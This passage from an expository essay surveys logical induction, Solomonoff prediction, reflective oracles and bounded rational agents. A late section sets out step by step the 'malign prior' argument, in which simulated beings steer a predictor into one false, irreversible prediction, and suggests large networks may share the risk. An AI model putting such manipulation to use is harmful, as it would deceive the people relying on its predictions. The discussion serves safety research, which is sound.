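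A self-referential sentence illustrates the conflict. Let φ be "the reasoner's probability for φ is below 1% on infinitely many days". Suppose φ is false. Then from some day on, the reasoner's probability for φ is always at least 1%. This is a simple law that she can check day by day, and she approaches certainty in it. Since the law implies that φ is false, her probability for φ must fall towards 0, which contradicts the law. So φ is true, and if her probability for it converges, the limit is at most 1%. The same construction works for any percentage above 0. The argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because its probability for the law may not approach 1.

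## What guarantees in the limit say about a reasoner with finite time

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls a logical inductor "a model of a bounded reasoner" and suggests improving the model to make progress on bounded rationality. The word "bounded" describes the traders, which must run in polynomial time, much better than it describes the algorithm they cannot exploit. Most of the theorems about that algorithm describe what happens eventually rather than by any particular day.

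### Where the time limit applies

LIA has to prevent every efficient trader from exploiting it, and no market that runs in polynomial time could do so, because an efficient trader could simulate its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time. The running time depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries fractions, and the paper doesn't specify either order.

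Suppose that on day 10 the combined strategy mentions 100 sentences, and MarketMaker tries only prices that are multiples of a tenth of a cent. There are about 10^300 possible price lists, and MarketMaker may have to check each one against all 2^100, or about 10^30, ways of assigning true or false to the sentences.

The claim that an inductor outpaces deduction compares days, not computing time. A program that takes 2^n steps on input n needs only 1,024 steps on input 10, so running it is much faster than computing LIA's prices for day 10. LIA saves computation only on questions that take even longer than its own price search, such as the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π for large n. Garrabrant and colleagues use the more accurate phrase "deductively limited", since on day n LIA has only the proofs that the deductive process has output so far, but there is no limit on the time it can take to set its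 prices.

Two logical inductors can also need very different amounts of computation. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* starts with any inductor and considers the sentences φₙ, where φₙ is true exactly when the inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. These prices approach 50 cents. The post then constructs a second, slower inductor whose traders have enough time to compute the first one's prices. The second inductor can therefore learn to price the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near $0. Both inductors satisfy the logical induction criterion, but the average of their prices does not. The average is about 75 cents when φₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false, so a polynomial-time trader can tell from the price whether φₙ is true. It gains about 25 cents per sentence by buying at 75 cents and selling at 25.

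### Why nobody can compute how long to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to settle. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives an extreme example. We can keep only an ordinary logical inductor's prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the nth being day 2^(2^n). If we relabel these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the result is a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. A trader that takes 2^(n³) steps on new day n runs in polynomial time in the original day number, because 2^(2^n) exceeds 2^(n³) from new day 10 onwards.

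If the original inductor first became confident of a theorem on day 65,536, the relabelled one does so on day 4, after the same computation. The number of days until convergence therefore means little unless we know how long each day's computation takes. The converse of the theorem fails, since prices can be good on the selected days and never settle on the days between.

No computable rule can say in general how many days to wait. Suppose that a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 2 cents, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

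1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Go through ever smaller margins and ever later days, looking for a day after the named one on which the price of φ is still outside the margin.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, say at 97 cents. The price is then below 98 cents on every sufficiently late day, so the second search finds such a day when it uses a margin of 2 cents. One of the two searches always ends, so the method would settle whether any sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, which no program can do. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor.

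The proof does not rule out computable bounds for restricted kinds of sentence, such as statements about digits of π, which a computer can always settle given enough time. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the trade-off might be worth studying, but nobody appears to have published a convergence rate for logical inductors since then.

LIA's construction does imply a limit on the number of certain mistakes. Consider the trader from the argument for provability induction, which buys one theorem at a time for less than 90 cents and waits for the proof. If it is tenth on TradingFirm's list, its total winnings stay below $3 times 2^11, or $6,144. It gains at least 10 cents on each purchase, so LIA can sell to it at such a price at most about 61,000 times. If it is 100th on the list, the limit is about 10^32 times.

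These limits apply to the number of purchases, and the trader has to wait for a proof after each purchase before making the next. If the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 10^n, the trader might buy on day 1, wait until day 10, buy again and wait until day 10^10. Its third purchase would then pay off on day 10^(10^10). LIA could be wrong about every theorem in between without the trader buying another share.

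### Ruining day 23

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, as in the earlier example where all prices are set to 0 on day 23.

To see why, suppose that some trader exploits the ruined market. We can write the false prices for day 23 into the trader's program, so that it makes the same trades in the original market. The prices in the two markets differ only on day 23, when the trader buys or sells a finite number of shares, so its winnings differ by a finite amount. It therefore exploits the original market too, which is impossible.

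No finite record of prices can show whether a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, even if the record covers 10^100 days. Suppose one program prices every sentence at 0 for 10^100 days and then switches to LIA's prices, while another copies LIA for 10^100 days and then prices every sentence at 0 forever. Only the first is a logical inductor, although the second has better prices on every day that anyone could live to see.

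So we can't use a theorem about all logical inductors to work out what any of them believes on a particular day. For example, a logical inductor gives each possible value of a digit of π a probability of about one tenth if the digit is late enough in the sequence, but any particular digit we name may come too early. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests using a theory of bounded rationality to predict the results of machine learning experiments so that nobody needs to run them. Guarantees in the limit aren't enough for this, because experiments end after a finite time. Researchers would need theorems about a specific algorithm, with its list of traders and its running time specified.

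Solomonoff's bound on the total error of M is more informative than a guarantee in the limit, because it holds after any number of observations. If we replaced M's prediction at step 23 with the worst possible one, a guarantee in the limit would still hold and the total error would still be finite, but we would also know that the total had risen by at most 1. The bound is less useful when its constant is large. On a badly chosen universal machine, the constant could be millions of bits, and M could then predict poorly for a very long time.

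"Bounded" can refer to the programs or traders that a method consults, to the method itself or to its errors.

| Method | Time its programs or traders may use | Can a computer run it? | Guarantee after a finite time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Unlimited | No | Expected total error stays within a bound set by the environment's complexity |
| M with fixed caps on length and time | A fixed number of steps | Yes | Total loss is at most the length of the program that produces the data, if that program is within the caps |
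| Filan and colleagues' speed prior | Unlimited, with a penalty for slow programs | Yes, to any chosen accuracy, but very slowly | Errors grow at most like log n on deterministic sequences that take polynomial time to compute |
| LIA | Polynomial in the number of the day | Yes, but very slowly | No computable bound on when a theorem's price settles near $1 |

### Limiting beliefs that fail the test

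*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs, P∞, fail the logical induction criterion, even though the prices that converge to them satisfy it. An efficient trader could exploit a market that used P∞, or any other prices that never change, as its prices every day.

The proof uses sentences about the first bits of an unknown sequence. Exactly one of the 2^m possible strings of m bits is right, so their prices must add up to $1. If we start with the cheaper of the two one-bit strings and keep choosing the cheaper continuation, the m-bit string we reach costs at most 1/2^m of a dollar. Each day, the trader sells its shares and spends a dollar on the next string in a list of all strings. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, and it never has more than a dollar at risk. When it reaches the ten-bit string on the cheap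 path, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. In a world where the sequence follows that path, those shares are worth at least $1,024, and the value of the shares it buys in later strings on the path grows without limit.

The same trader can lose money when prices move. If it spends a dollar on shares of a string at 1/1,024 of a dollar each and the price falls to 1/4,096 overnight, it loses 75 cents when it sells.

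The post concludes that the criterion seems too strong, because it restricts how prices move towards their limit as well as the limit itself. One of the two ways it offers to weaken the criterion is to count a trader's unlimited winnings only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The path along which prices fall to 0 is a single sequence, and no program can print it, because uniform non-dogmatism keeps the prices along any computable sequence from falling to 0.

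The other is to require that the trader's wealth tends to infinity. In the proof, the trader is down a dollar on most days even in its best world, and is rich only on the rare days when it holds the right string. A comment on the post sketches a trader that would also defeat constant prices under this rule. Like the trader in the argument for non-dogmatism, it halves its spending each time and still gets at least one share, but it buys a stronger sentence with each purchase. It keeps all the shares, so if all the sentences are true, its wealth grows without limit and never falls back.

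A defence of the original criterion relies on unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. Constant prices can suit only one deductive process. A market that always prices φ at 30 cents, for example, fails for any process that proves φ. We want a method that works for every deductive process and sets its prices by what has been proved so far. According to Eisenstat's result, any such method that meets the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original one. Weakening the criterion would then admit no new general methods, only prices made to fit a process whose theorems someone already knew. This is a good reply if the result holds, but the proof may need further technical assumptions.

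The logical induction criterion tests how a reasoner learns, not how good its beliefs are. A reasoner that was given P∞ and never changed its beliefs would fail the criterion, even though its probabilities would be coherent and dominate M.

### Cheaper agents and estimators

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a relative of the logical inductor that needs much less computation. Its agent makes a series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is a 1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's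 estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction meets both requirements. In each round, each hypothesis bids up to the reward it predicts, but no more than the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that delivers at least the reward it predicts never runs out of money.

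If the hypotheses may take on the order of t² steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more, such as t² log t. It needs far less computation than LIA because the auction only has to find the highest bid, while MarketMaker has to find consistent prices for many sentences at once. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent must have some extra time. If it ran within the hypotheses' time limit, one of them could simulate it, always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

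The guarantees are still about the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing time on any given problem, or what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture. In their construction, hypotheses start with nothing and receive an allowance each round. A larger allowance lets hypotheses bid sooner, but it also lets the agent overestimate its rewards by more. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(t · i²) in round t. From its allowance alone, the third hypothesis can bid 0.6 after about 124 rounds, but the tenth needs about 6 × 10^25. With an allowance of 1/(√t · i²), the tenth would need only about 940 rounds, but the limit on overestimation would rise from about 0.012 to 0.10 per round over the first 1,000 rounds.

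The main attraction of a logical inductor is that its estimates for related claims are consistent with one another. The agent's criterion also doesn't ensure this, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) limits the reasoner's own computing time. It begins with an example in which a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers 10-to-1 odds against the number being prime. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the probability that it is prime from about 6% to a little over 20%. The bet is therefore worth taking, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099. The estimate makes sense because 7614829 is one of many numbers that might have appeared on the plate.

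Kosoy therefore fixes a probability distribution over questions of each size k, and scores an estimator P by its average squared error. P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks towards 0 at a specified rate as k grows. For example, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are yes-or-no questions about their hidden inputs that no polynomial-time program can answer noticeably better than by guessing. An estimator that always answers 1/2 is then optimal. Its average squared error is 1/4, compared with about 1/2 for a program that guesses yes or no.

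Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Their values for two incompatible claims add up to their value for the claim that one or the other is true. Of the claims they rate between 60% and 70% likely, close to that proportion are true, provided such claims are not too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average.

Kosoy shows how to build an estimator when a program can efficiently produce sample questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, the program might choose two large primes and output their product, along with whether the smaller prime ends in a 1. The estimator tries every program of at most l bits on l⁴ sample questions and uses the one with the smallest total squared error. If l is 20, it tries about two million programs on 160,000 samples. At 1,000 steps per run, the search takes about four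 days on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

For other problems, no optimal estimator exists unless it receives extra information for each size of question. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether the Ack(k,k)-th digit of π is even. One rival always answers yes and another always answers no, so at every size one of them has no error. An optimal estimator would have to come close to the better of the two at every size, so it would have to compute the digit. A logical inductor can settle on one half for such questions, because a trader that always bets on "even" wins only about half its bets in the long run. Kosoy's definition compares estimators size by size, so an estimator that answers one half isn't optimal.

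The definition still doesn't constrain an estimator's answers at any particular size. The error term ε(k) need only shrink as k grows, so an optimal estimator would remain optimal even if we ruined its answers to every question of size 23.

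## Whether knowing one's own computations makes an agent effective and understandable

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences about what programs output. LIA is a program, so some of those sentences are about the probabilities it assigns. Solomonoff's predictor M has no comparable beliefs about itself unless someone changes its definition. An agent with accurate beliefs about its own computations might make better choices and be easier for people to understand. The theorems about logical inductors give much stronger support for the accuracy of these beliefs than for either benefit.

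### Prices for sentences about prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor learns to price sentences about its own current prices correctly, a property they call introspection. Suppose a program can write out the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in polynomial time. On each day n, the inductor also prices the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 70 and 80 cents". The price of this second sentence approaches $1 over the days when it is true and $0 over the days when it is false. The theorem doesn't cover days when the price of φₙ is very close to either end of the range. With a margin of 1 cent, it covers prices of 74 and 68 cents but not 70.5, although the margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass.

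Traders can enforce introspection because their formulas take the current day's prices as inputs. Suppose φₙ costs 74 cents, and the sentence saying that its price is between 70 and 80 cents costs only 60. A trader can buy that sentence and wait for the deductive process to confirm it. Trades can't change abruptly with price, so the trader must buy less as the price of φₙ nears 70 or 80 cents, which is why the theorem needs a margin.

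The inductor also learns which programs halt. If an efficient program lists other programs that all halt, the price on day n of "program n halts" approaches $1 as n grows, however long the listed programs run. If the axioms prove that none of the listed programs halts, the price approaches 0. Some programs run forever although the axioms can't prove it, and non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "this program halts" above 0. But the price on day n of "this program halts within 2^n steps" approaches 0, and the same holds for any other computable limit on the number of steps. An agent could use such prices to decide whether to wait for one of its own calculations to finish, although LIA includes no rule for making that decision.

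### A sentence about its own price

One would expect introspection to fail on self-referential sentences. Let χₙ be the day-n version of the earlier sentence, true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. We can construct such a sentence in ordinary logic, much as Gödel constructed one that is true exactly when it has no proof. A reasoner who is sure either way about χₙ is wrong, because a price near $1 makes it false and a price near $0 makes it true.

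Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents, because buyers would profit if it kept falling below 49 cents and sellers would profit if it kept rising above 51. The price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it is above or below.

Each χₙ still has a definite truth value. It is true at a price of 49.9999 cents and false at 50.0001. Once day n is over, anyone with enough time can compute the price precisely and determine whether the sentence is true. Introspection doesn't conflict with this result, because the price of χₙ falls inside the margin that the theorem doesn't cover.

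The same argument works for any other threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think the following claim is to be true, "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80% and the claim becomes true. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to such claims approaches 80%.

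### Trust in later beliefs

An agent that plans to think further needs some estimate of how reliable its later beliefs will be. Garrabrant and colleagues first define an expected value for any quantity X between 0 and 1 whose value the axioms determine, such as the output of a program. The expected value on day n is the average price of the n sentences "X is above 0", "X is above 1/n" and so on up to "X is above (n−1)/n". If the prices on day 4 are 100, 80, 40 and 20 cents, the expected value is 0.60.

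"Logical Induction" proves that the price of φₙ on day n approaches the inductor's expectation of its price on a later day, even one as late as day 2^n. If the inductor gives equal probability to later prices of 90 and 30 cents, today's price should be about 60 cents. If it were 50 cents, a trader could buy now, sell later and make 10 cents on average.

Another theorem, self-trust, shows roughly that if the inductor learned today that it will later price φₙ above 95 cents, it would give φₙ a probability of at least about 95%, even if its current price for φₙ is low.

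This trust needs an exception for paradoxes. Suppose φₙ is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents. Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so its probability should be 0, not 50%. The theorem therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 around p. An inductor can then trust its later beliefs in general while expecting them to be wrong about a particular paradox.

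All these guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the inductor will have learned by a given day how a particular sentence relates to the inductor's own prices.

### Solomonoff predictors that can predict themselves

M is in a worse position, because a world that contains M may match none of its hypotheses. A natural fix is to give every program an oracle, a device that answers some set of questions no computer can answer. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why an ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem. The best predictor for programs with oracle A can't be computed with A. It can be computed with a stronger oracle, but if programs may use that oracle too, the best predictor for them can't be computed with it either.

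The reflective oracle used in Chiang and Wyeth's mixture avoids this regress by answering some queries at random. When a program queries the oracle about whether another program outputs a 1 with probability above p, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

Wyeth and colleagues illustrate this with a program that queries an oracle about the program's own output. The query is whether the program will output a 1 with probability above one half, and the program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would never output a 1, and wrong if it always answered no, because the program would always output a 1. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes half the time. The program then outputs a 1 with probability exactly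 one half, the only case in which the oracle may randomise. This resembles how a market prices χₙ at 50 cents.

A program can also use the oracle to estimate another program's probabilities. It queries the oracle on whether a probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten answers narrow the probability to a range of width 1/1,024. This lets a program calculate the predictions of a mixture that includes programs of its own kind.

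Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended them the same year to agents that make a series of decisions. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. So a computer can approximate the repaired predictor in the limit, as it can M's own predictions, but it still can't compute how close its current approximation is.

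Kusum shows that such a predictor can correct its own systematic errors. If the events it gives a probability of about 70% happen 80% of the time, a hypothesis in its class could copy its predictions but raise those near 70% to 80%. The copy would lose about 0.037 bits less on average on each of these occasions. If the correction takes 50 bits to describe, including a constant for the method of description, the predictor can never fall more than 50 bits behind the copy, so the pattern can last for at most about 1,350 occasions. Kusum uses such comparisons to prove that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including those that no program could generate.

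*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, identifies a drawback of the original reflective oracles. If a program never outputs anything, the oracle may divide the missing probability arbitrarily between 0 and 1, and this split affects the mixture. They define a different oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture's predictions and leaves the missing probability out. However, all agents that use it must share one prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future. Predictions in computable worlds converge to correct ones even without this change.

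Reflective predictors, like logical inductors, have beliefs about themselves. A computer can run the logical induction algorithm (LIA), but LIA may take an unknown amount of time to gain self-knowledge. The reflective predictors' total loss stays within a fixed limit after any number of observations, but no computer can run them exactly.

### Acting on beliefs about oneself

LIA produces probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is not a decision-making algorithm. The obvious way to make decisions with its probabilities is to calculate the expected reward given each available action and choose the action with the highest expected reward.

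Meulemans and colleagues study agents of this sort that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can learn that it resembles other agents. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. If the agent believes with 90% probability that its copy will make the same choice, the expected value of cooperating is 0.9 × $2 = $1.80, and that of defecting is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.20. Standard game theory instead treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting always pays $1 more, and both copies end up with $1.

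This is an advantage when agents share a design, provided that one accepts evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what others will do. Causal decision theorists object that an agent's choice to cooperate doesn't cause its copy to cooperate.

Self-prediction can also reduce the need for planning. An agent can compare its immediate options and use its model of itself to predict everything it will do afterwards. As the model learns from these improved choices, looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three. But the proof that this process reaches the best policy assumes that the self-model predicts almost as well after an unusual action as after a typical one. Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff mixtures violate this assumption.

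### Actions that the agent never takes

An agent that uses a logical inductor can also misjudge unusual actions. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a certain 50 cents and a gamble that would always pay a dollar, though nobody can prove this in advance. On day n, the price of "the agent gambles today" is 1/n² dollars, and the price of "the agent gambles today and wins" is a fifth of that. The ratio of the two prices implies a 20% chance of winning if the agent gambles, so the gamble appears to be worth 20 cents. The agent therefore takes the 50 cents every day and never observes anything that contradicts the 20% estimate.

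A trader who knows the estimate is bad can sell one share of the first sentence and buy one of the second each day. Both shares turn out worthless, so on day n the trader keeps the price difference of 0.8/n² dollars. This is 0.8 cents on day 10, and the total over all days is only about $1.32. The trader can't raise its stake to n² shares, because until the agent acts there is an open world where the agent gambles and loses, and the trader's possible losses would have no limit. So the trader never exploits the market, and the bad estimate can last forever. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out in 2017 that maximising expected reward on an inductor's probabilities fails for reasons of this kind.

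The reflective agents have a similar weakness. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents settle into behaviour in which each one does what is best according to its own beliefs, and its observations don't contradict those beliefs. An agent can therefore keep a false belief about an action it hasn't tried.

One remedy is to act partly at random. If the agent gambled on a random 1% of days, the price of "the agent gambles today" would stay near 1 cent, and the trader's profits would grow until the estimate improved. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. They prove that as a group of such agents learns to play an unknown game, the probability that an agent's policy is within any fixed margin of its best reply to the others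 approaches 1.

An agent that chooses at random will make some bad choices. Oesterheld and colleagues also find it implausible that rationality should require an agent to randomise, and they developed their theory of bounded rational agents partly to avoid this requirement.

### Judging hypotheses by their promises

Their test case, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, is a choice whose payoffs depend on the agent's own program. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this occasion, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice in advance. If it knew it would choose A, then B would be worth 1 and it should choose B. If it knew it would choose B, then B would be worth 0 and it should choose A. So no deterministic agent can know its choice in advance and also choose optimally.

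Oesterheld and colleagues replace this demand with the two requirements that their auction meets. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, it may keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts higher rewards than its own estimate only if, in tests, the rewards fall short of those predictions by a total that grows without limit.

The hypothesis "choose A and expect 0.5" is accurate whenever the agent tests it, so its shortfall stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and the agent's estimate is eventually always at least 0.5. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.5 in the long run. B gives no reward whenever the agent chooses it, so choosing B in 10% of rounds would lower the average to 0.45. The agent must therefore choose A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

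The hypothesis "choose B and expect 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each test yields a reward of 0 and adds 1 to the hypothesis's shortfall. The agent can test it less and less often, for example in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With this schedule, it makes 20 tests in the first million rounds and gives up a total reward of 10.

Unlike regret, the usual measure of learning, the criterion does not take into account what B would have paid in rounds when the agent chose A. Minimising regret here has the strange result of lowering the agent's earnings. An agent that always chose A would earn 0.5 per round but have a regret of 0.5, because B would have paid 1 each time. A deterministic agent minimises its regret by choosing each option half the time, which reduces its regret to 0.25 per round but also halves its earnings to 0.25.

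Two of these agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, some pair of agents that meets the criterion settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. So an outsider who knows only that both agents meet the criterion can't predict whether they will cooperate.

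This agent handles a decision about its own program without explicit beliefs about that program, using only a record of what happened when it followed each hypothesis. An agent therefore doesn't need accurate introspection to act well in such cases, and the gamble example suggests that accurate introspection isn't enough either. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with some pseudorandom choices could be used to build an agent that meets their criterion. They have not proved this conjecture, which would connect the two theories if true.

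### A clear standard and opaque experts

The argument for logical induction ends with the claim that a good theory makes a system easier to understand and rely on. The logical induction criterion is clear enough to state in one sentence about traders and unlimited profit. If we know that a system satisfies it, we know that certain mistakes can't continue forever, but not why the system believes a particular sentence today.

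To explain a price in LIA, we would have to look at the traders whose trades produced it. LIA could report that one trader bought a third of a share at 47 cents and another sold a third. This shows which traders moved the price and by how much, but the reasons for the trades are in the traders' code. LIA runs that code without analyzing it, as Solomonoff's predictor does with its programs.

Introspection doesn't help an outside observer much, because it concerns what the inductor's prices are, and the observer can already read those from the list of prices. Explaining why a trader wrote a particular order would require a language for describing the trader's reasoning, which the theorems don't provide. The theory also doesn't predict what an inductor will be able to do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory sets no upper limit on the reasoner's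 abilities and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take.

### Hypotheses that manipulate the reasoner

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, discussed in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, that unread programs in the universal prior could be actively harmful. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

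1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these.
2. Such beings could work out that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They could write out the data that one of these reasoners has probably seen, followed by bits of their own choosing, in a place that is easy to specify in their universe.
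4. A short program could then simulate their universe and print what is written there. It would predict the reasoner's data correctly until an important decision, and then make a false prediction that led the reasoner to do what the beings wanted.

Whether this works depends on the lengths of the programs. The honest program has to specify the laws of the reasoner's world and where in that world the data come from. Suppose that takes 1,000 bits, while the manipulative program takes 990. As long as both fit the data, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the manipulative one. When it finally makes its false prediction, M gives the true bit a probability of about one in a thousand. Observing that bit eliminates the manipulative program, and M has lost about 10 bits. Solomonoff's bound allows a loss of about 1,000 bits, so the theorem still holds, but one false prediction may be enough if the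 decision based on it can't be reversed.

The beings can save bits by focusing on data that lead to important decisions, while the honest program has to pick out the same data from everything else in its world. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a modified Solomonoff predictor might consider such facts about its own situation. But civilisations could respond by running copies of the modified predictor and feeding them the same data followed by manipulative bits.

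Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the malign prior argument. Cole Wyeth originally thought that if the universal prior gave real weight to being in a simulation whose controllers would interfere, then so should we, and there was no attack to worry about. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he has partly changed his mind. David Matolcsi says in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the argument and that a more general one can replace it. If so, a different theory of prediction would not remove the danger.

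Another objection is that the argument requires the beings to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computation than it does. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts this requirement but replies that such differences in computation are common, because programs that solve the same problem differ greatly in efficiency.

LIA leaves a gap of this kind. It needs far more time than any of its traders, and a trader's time limit can be any polynomial, so a simulation that takes 10^50 steps fits within some trader's limit. But a manipulative program in M keeps its share of the weight by predicting the same things as the honest programs, while a trader that agrees with the market price earns nothing. A trader has to correct mistakes to become richer, and LIA's construction limits how much it can ever win.

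A manipulative trader could still save its budget for the one sentence that a decision depends on. Better-informed traders would bet against it, but the price would settle where the orders balanced, just as traders with probabilities of 80% and 30% produced a price of 47 cents. The logical induction criterion permits bad prices on any finite number of days, so it gives less protection against a single serious mistake than Solomonoff's bound does, and even that bound may not be enough.

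### Trained systems

Engineers have made progress on mathematical reasoning without explicitly using either theory. Meulemans and colleagues report large gains in mathematics and programming from training a model to predict existing data and then rewarding it for success on tasks. Neither stage requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is good evidence that people can build capable reasoners without one. This fits the remark in Critch's slides that a system might deal with logical uncertainty only "implicitly", since a model that solves a hard problem has to choose promising steps before working out where they lead.

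The gains don't show that these models have reliable beliefs about their own computations. Falck and colleagues found a related weakness, which is that language models' predictions drift in foreseeable ways. A logical inductor's prices eventually lose any drift that an efficient trader could exploit. Here an ideal helps to identify a fault in a working system, although the condition Falck and colleagues used came from Bayesian theory and did not need logical induction.

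Success on mathematical problems also reveals little about how a model reaches its answers. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a neural network large enough to simulate simple worlds could have the same problem with manipulative programs as Solomonoff induction. Ruling that out would require examining what the network computes.
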